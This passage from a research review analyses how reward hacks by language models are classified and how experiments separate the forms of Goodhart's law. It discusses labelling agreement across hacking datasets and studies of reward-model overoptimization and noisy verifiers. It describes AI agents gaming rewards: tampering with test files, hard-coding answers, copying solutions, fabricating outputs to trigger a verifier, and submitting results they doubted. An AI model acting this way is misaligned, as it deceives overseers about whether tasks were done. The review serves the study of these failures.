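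Deshpande and colleagues also ran several detector models three times each on the same conversations. On average, a model's labels agreed across runs 90.1% of the time (κ = 0.795), nearly the same as the agreement among the three best models (90.9%, κ = 0.812). Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from random variation within each model.

Consistency varied a great deal by category:

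| Category | Agreement across repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Test case targeting | 100% |
| Tool abuse | 100% |
| Resource exploitation | 100% |
| Style manipulation | 70.0% |
| Runtime manipulation | 57.1% |

These percentages may come from very few cases, since 57.1% could be 4 out of 7. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Tool abuse, which includes copying solutions from the web, is one of the categories where the models' descriptions matched the human labels worst, with scores between 0 and 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match.

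### Eleven sources in one scheme

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined data from eleven public sources, including TRACE, into 92,761 rows. They sorted the behaviours into six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. They kept or derived the verdict on whether each case was a hack from its source, and used rules to translate the source's other labels into the six categories. They didn't ask coders to read the cases again.

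The rules differ by source. The rule for School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks, searches the description of the cheating method for words about style. The rule for MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts, uses labels from human reviewers. If a transcript has several labels, the rule uses only the first that applies from a fixed list starting with sabotage, so a transcript in which an agent sabotaged one part of a task and hard-coded another would appear only under deception, the category for sabotage.

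For TRACE, the rules go by group, so they can't separate acts that its 54 subcategories distinguish. The published summary lists three of TRACE's groups next to three subcategories of evaluation gaming. If both lists are in the same order, some results look odd:

| Act in TRACE | Category under the rules | Category that the definitions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a test's time limit | Evaluation gaming (test modification) | Environment exploitation |
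| Flooding code with comments | Evaluation gaming (hardcoded lookup) | Output style gaming |
| Copying a solution from the web | Evaluation gaming (coverage gaming) | Evaluation gaming (answer-key extraction) |

The same act can also fall into two categories. Rewriting the test file so that wrong answers pass counts as reward tampering in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game, while rewriting a test file so that everything passes counts as evaluation gaming in TRACE. A researcher who used the merged data to compare the two categories would therefore partly be comparing the two sources.

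Quan and colleagues report no check of the translation by independent coders. They acknowledge that the original labels vary in quality. Human reviewers verified the labels in TRACE and MALT, language models verified some of the others, and one source had no verification. The sources treat failed attempts differently from HackTrace. Two of them label failed attempts separately, and the merged scheme excludes those attempts from its yes-or-no labels.

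Converting existing labels into the four forms would be even harder, because a label such as "test modification" doesn't show whether the AI system counts as a tool or an agent.

### Do coders agree more on what they can see?

A plausible hypothesis is that coders agree more on observable acts and locations than on causal mechanisms, because they can point to an edited file but have to infer why a proxy failed. The figures support the part about observable acts and locations fairly well. In *BaitBench*, judges agreed least on the no-signal task. For all 41 hacks that both judges flagged on that task, the evidence came from the course of the run and was not directly visible in the submitted code. The steps they cited as evidence typically spanned about half of the run, compared with a third for all the hacks that both judges flagged across the benchmark.

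HackTrace's results also support labelling the broad location of a hack rather than the exact act. Hard-coding and special-casing both happen in the solution, while test tampering and, judging by its name, evaluation bypass both concern how the solution is checked, so coders who disagreed about the category usually still agreed about the location.

But knowing where a hack occurs doesn't guarantee agreement on its label. TRACE groups both runtime manipulation and resource exploitation under execution environment hacks, yet repeated runs agreed on 57% of the first and 100% of the second. A coder can in principle observe expected results being written to a file that the tests will read later, but this may look like ordinary engineering until the coder works out what the file is for.

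The second half of the hypothesis remains untested, because none of these studies measured agreement on mechanisms. *BaitBench* came closest, with a second stage of judgement that assigned each hack to one or more "mechanism families". Some families resemble the values for how a proxy failed. "Selecting favorable runs" is close to noise, and "rewriting scoring mechanism" is an intervention. Others, such as "fabricating result evidence", describe acts instead. Prasad and colleagues report agreement for the first stage but not for the second.

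One kind of label does bear on the adversarial form. Gemini 3 Flash read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges had flagged. In 113 of them, the agent had questioned whether its method was valid and then submitted the result anyway. Under the moderate rule for when an AI system counts as an agent, these runs are good candidates for the adversarial form. The labels had no second coder, only a check for internal contradictions, which found 28 in 675 outputs.

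Labels that depend on whether the agent questioned its method can change when the act doesn't. Half of the runs used a prompt that told agents not to rely on leaks or other shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of matching runs in which the agent hacked under both prompts. The agent questioned its method in 9.7% of the runs with the ordinary prompt (about 23) and 26.5% of those with the warning (about 63). Part of the increase may be justified, because the warning told the agents what people wanted. Still, if questioning the method made a hack adversarial, the number of adversarial cases would nearly triple, while a coder who recorded only the act would count the same number of hacks under both prompts.

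The *BaitBench* runs would suit a direct test of the hypothesis. Two coders could label each run twice, once by location and once by how the proxy failed. Researchers could then compare the two kappas on the same cases, so neither set would be harder than the other. The shortcut planted in each task is known, so they could also check whether the labels the coders agreed on were correct.

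## Experiments that manipulate the cause of a proxy failure

A researcher who builds a proxy failure on purpose can look up facts that a coder has to guess, such as how good the untampered results were at the same score. She can also change only one suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away. If the four forms describe real causes, she should be able to tell them apart this way, and the remedy that works should be the one that matches the form.

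### Curves for true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reports an early experiment of this kind. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold model's score for its answers changed.

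They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the distance from the starting model, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, so the best of 1,000 answers is at a distance of about 2.4. The gold score R followed these curves:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

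R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict their results up to n = 60,000.

Gao et al. linked α to the regressional form and β mostly to the extremal form. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so the difference between its slope and α measures how much of the optimization went into selecting noise. Normal or bounded noise can slow the rise of the gold score but can't make it fall. They expected the gold score's fall to come mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They couldn't separate the causal form from the regressional one, and the experiment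 didn't cover the adversarial form.

This is an interpretation of the curves, not a test of the forms, because the experiment never varied noise and range separately. A larger proxy model probably both makes fewer random errors and copes better with unusual answers. Heavy-tailed noise can also bend the curve down without any change in the relationship between proxy and goal, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang later proved, and Gao and colleagues allowed for noise that broke their assumptions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a mathematical model that separates how far the language model may move from how much preference data the proxy gets. That is closer to separating range from noise, although extra data can also widen the range the proxy has seen.

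The 2022 experiments tested one remedy, a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. It had the same effect as stopping early, the usual advice for the extremal form, and someone still has to decide where to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

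They also predicted the effect of collecting fresh judgements and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation. If α and β stay the same and the distances are additive, the gold score rises by β × d × log k. With the values above, d = 10 and k = 4, it would rise from 5.4 to 8.2. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining should repair extremal failures and leave regressional ones unchanged. This prediction would be useful in a catalogue, but they did not test it.

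*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies algorithms that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results too. Because models often learn to write longer answers, the researchers added a correction for length, but it didn't relieve the overoptimization and may have made it worse. If length had been the whole cause, a working correction should have removed the failure. A coder who attributed the failure to length alone would have recommended the wrong repair.

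### A wall in the space of policies

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explain some failures geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Every possible policy is then a point in a shape with flat sides, and every reward is a direction in the same space.

A woman on a flat floor wants to get as far north as she can, but she follows a compass that points 60° east of north. Each metre she walks takes her half a metre north. After 10 metres she reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Each metre she slides south-east along the wall still takes her 0.26 metres in the compass's direction, but it also takes her 0.71 metres south. After about seven metres of sliding, she has lost all the northward progress she made. If the compass had been only 30° off, she would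 have slid north-west along the wall and kept moving north.

Karwowski and colleagues tested proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. Because the proxies were randomly generated, this figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully chosen proxy will fail.

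Their explanation doesn't use the four forms, but the decision procedure classifies the failure fairly clearly as extremal. There is no noise and no second agent, so it isn't regressional or adversarial. It isn't causal either, because every other point on the floor that is equally far in the compass's direction is further south than the woman at the wall, so sampling wouldn't help her. The failure resembles Garrabrant's circle example, in which a limit on the possible outcomes broke the proxy.

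Stopping early, the remedy that the extremal form predicts, also worked. The regulator needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. She stops as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its full rate. For the 60° compass, the threshold is 0.87 metres per metre, so the woman stops at the wall. In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall every time, as the theorem behind it guarantees when θ is a valid upper bound.

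But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 30° compass example illustrates the loss: the threshold is 0.5, so the woman stops at the wall even though sliding along it would have taken her north. She stops because the rule protects every goal within 30° of the compass, and sliding would have set some of them back. If she sets θ too low, the rule may not protect her.

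### Breaking the proxy only at the top

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, came closer to producing a single form of Goodhart's law in isolation. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except at the highest proxy scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Because they built in this change, we know in advance that the relationship between proxy and true reward is different at extreme scores, as in the extremal form.

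If the reversed region is the top 5%, the best of 10 answers falls inside it 40% of the time, and the best of 50 does so 92% of the time. The true reward therefore rose at first and then fell as the number of answers increased.

The successful remedy was to select less strictly, which matches both the form and the failure. "Soft" best-of-n sampling picks an answer at random but favors higher scores, and an adjustable setting controls how strongly. With the top 5% reversed, the tuned version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached roughly 50.

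Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that would make the right amount of selection easy to find. It says that under best-of-n sampling, the average of any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. This is too strong. Let u be an answer's proxy score as a percentile, from 0 to 1, and let the true reward be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. Its average under best-of-n sampling is

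n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

This climbs to 0.55 at n = 4, drops to 0.45 at about n = 26, then climbs towards 1. A regulator who stopped at the first peak would miss nearly half of the available reward. The conclusion does hold when the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy increases, as they designed it to do in their example.

In a second experiment, they trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, either with clean labels or with 25% label noise. In runs with noisy labels, the true reward could again peak and then fall, and softer selection again avoided the fall. A coder who knew about the noise might have classified the failure as regressional, but the usual advice for that form, to keep taking the highest score, would have been wrong here. A model trained on wrong labels can learn consistent errors from them, so noise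 in the labels may not remain noise in the proxy. These runs don't establish that noise caused the fall, however, because small proxies may also fail on unusual answers when their labels are clean.

### Random errors and systematic errors

More recent experiments use a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong, in place of a reward model. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time:

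| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of right ones, at random | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
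| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

A model can't learn to trigger a verifier's random errors, so the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts stays constant throughout training. When the verifier accepted near misses, that share rose to almost 100% by about the fiftieth step, because a model can learn to trigger systematic errors. A researcher can therefore watch the share during training to tell whether a failure is only noise or comes from systematic errors. The error rate at the start is less useful for this, because it can be very low even in a run that later collapses.

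The regressional form predicts that the right response to the random errors is to continue training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction for known error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward and dividing the result by 0.7 restores the averages to 1 and 0. Such corrections improved training with both artificial and real verifier errors.

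The form is less informative about systematic errors. If we treat the model as a tool, adding a password such as "Certainly" or "python" to an answer is metric manipulation, so both cases are causal, but the damage was very different. The answers with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and gave −33.054 for the sum above when the answer is 79.637. The near-miss verifier is harder to place, because an almost correct answer earned full marks from the beginning, without any tampering.

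Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, held the number of verifier errors fixed and changed only their pattern. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 64 multiplication problems. At one extreme, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 shared the same one. The model was small enough for them to calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible answers at every step.

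This let them run a test very similar to the sampling test. If training only selected the accepted answers from those the original model gave, about 12.8% of them would be wrong. After training, 2.5% of accepted answers were wrong when each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% were wrong when all the problems shared one.

The difference arises because the problems share one set of parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is rejected makes the model less likely to give that answer on other problems, and training on one where it is accepted has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the pattern hardly mattered.

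The 16.0% isn't clearly above 12.8%, since its standard error is 5 percentage points and one of the ten runs had collapsed. On that evidence, sampling would leave most of the failure in place, so the failure isn't causal. But when the step size was three times as large, the figure rose to about 73%, which means sampling would remove most of the failure. The answer to the first question in the decision procedure therefore depended on a training setting that few incident reports would mention.

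Li and colleagues also compared repairs to the verifier. Repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. They advise fixing the wrong answers that the model tends to repeat across problems. An engineer would not have learned to look for those answers from any of the four forms.

### Intervening on a confounder

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer legal questions and rewarded for surface features such as citations, legal jargon and length. The model produced more of all of them, and its answers clustered at the maximum length. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, and their gains were almost uncorrelated. Training changed the features directly without improving the reasoning they were supposed to indicate. This fits the causal form if the model is a tool,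 although answers of that length may also be outside the range in which length indicated good reasoning.

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a causal remedy on systems that solve mathematics problems in steps. A language model proposes several next steps, a reward model scores them, and a search keeps those with the highest scores. Song and colleagues suspected that the reward model gave higher scores to certain phrases and styles because the people or programs that labelled its training data had favoured them. Style would then be a confounder, something that affects both the steps and their scores.

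To find it, they split the reward model's internal activity into features and looked for those that differed most between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They then scored each step with those features set to a range of values and averaged the scores, weighting each value by how common it was.

Suppose half of all steps contain a favoured phrase. A wrong step scores 0.9 with the phrase and 0.3 without it, while a correct step scores 0.95 with it and 0.7 without it. If only the wrong step contains the phrase, it scores higher than the correct step, 0.9 to 0.7. Averaging each step's scores with and without the phrase gives 0.6 for the wrong step and 0.825 for the correct one, so the correct step then scores higher.

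With two reward models and three language models, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. Accuracy improved for every combination of models. As a control, Song and colleagues adjusted randomly chosen features, and this had almost no effect on scores. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04 and barely changed the scores of normal steps.

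The control suggests that the selected features matter, but not that they are confounders. Song and colleagues chose them because their activity was higher or lower in wrong steps with high scores, so some may reflect the mistakes themselves rather than a style that happened to accompany them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* explains why a more direct check is difficult.

As that 2025 paper points out, it is very hard to cut an answer from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else.

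The search in this case only selects among steps that the language model has already proposed, so under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions the failure is regressional or extremal, not causal. A remedy taken from causal statistics still reduced the failure. The remedy loosely fits the advice for the regressional form, since it gives the regulator a proxy that tracks the goal more closely.

### Whether the form predicts the remedy

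The forms in this table are assignments under the decision procedure, except in the first row, which follows the researchers' own interpretation:

| Experiment | Question it helps to answer | Form | What helped | Does the form predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Range and noise, not separated | Regressional and extremal | Stopping early | Yes, for the extremal part |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Range | Extremal | Stopping early | Yes |
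| Khalaf and colleagues, reversed top scores | Range | Extremal | Softer selection | Yes |
| Khalaf and colleagues, noisy labels | Noise, not isolated | Regressional or extremal | Softer selection | Only if extremal |
| Egashira and colleagues, random errors | Noise | Regressional | Continuing to train | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Sampling | Varies with step size | Repairing repeated errors | No |
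| Song and colleagues | Which variable affects the score | Regressional or extremal | Averaging over style | Loosely |

The clearest matches come from experiments in which researchers built the failure from one known cause. These results are encouraging for the theory, but such experiments are also its easiest test, because the wrong remedy is unlikely to fix a failure that has only one cause. Results were less clear for proxies that researchers trained on data.

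A successful remedy is also weak evidence about which form a failure takes. Selecting less strictly helps both when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at high scores and when independent noise has a heavy tail. Stopping early would probably also have limited the damage from the "python" password, a causal failure. An engineer who tries this remedy first can therefore fix a failure without learning its form.

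None of the experiments in the table turns a second agent's goal on and off. In the school example, this would mean running the same exam and the same selection with and without the tutoring company. With language models, a researcher would need two models equally capable of tampering, only one of which has an aim of its own. She would also need to know that she had succeeded in giving it that aim. Gao and colleagues listed the adversarial form as a subject for future experiments.

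*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scheme. It sorts reward hacks by what they exploit: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the environment. It sorts remedies into those that make the reward less of a simplification, those that restrain the optimization, and those that update the evaluator along with the model. Restraining the optimization is close to the advice for the extremal form, but the other two groups don't correspond neatly to any single form.

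### What the tests require

All these experiments needed some access to the true goal. Gao and colleagues used a gold model, and Egashira and colleagues kept to arithmetic because a program can check it perfectly. Song and colleagues needed to know which steps were mathematically wrong. Khalaf and colleagues tuned their selection with a sample of true rewards, and Karwowski and colleagues suggested expert judgement as one way to estimate θ. A gold model is only a stand-in for people, so an experiment that uses one can miss any failure the gold model shares with the proxy.

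Several of the tests also need access to training. Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on customer ratings, and the ratings rise while the number of solved problems stays the same. The company could run the sampling test by taking the version from before this training, generating many answers, keeping those that would earn equally high ratings, and asking experts how many solve the customer's problem. It could look for an extremal failure by doing the same with versions saved at intervals during training and checking whether the number of solved problems rose before it fell. It could check for noise by collecting second ratings from other customers.

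The company can do this only if it kept the old versions and can afford the experts. Someone writing a catalogue entry from a published account usually has only the chatbot's final behaviour and perhaps a graph of the ratings. She can't rerun the training with a different step size or a repaired verifier, and there may be no agreed measure of whether a problem was really solved. A case record should therefore state whether somebody established the form by experiment or inferred it from a description.
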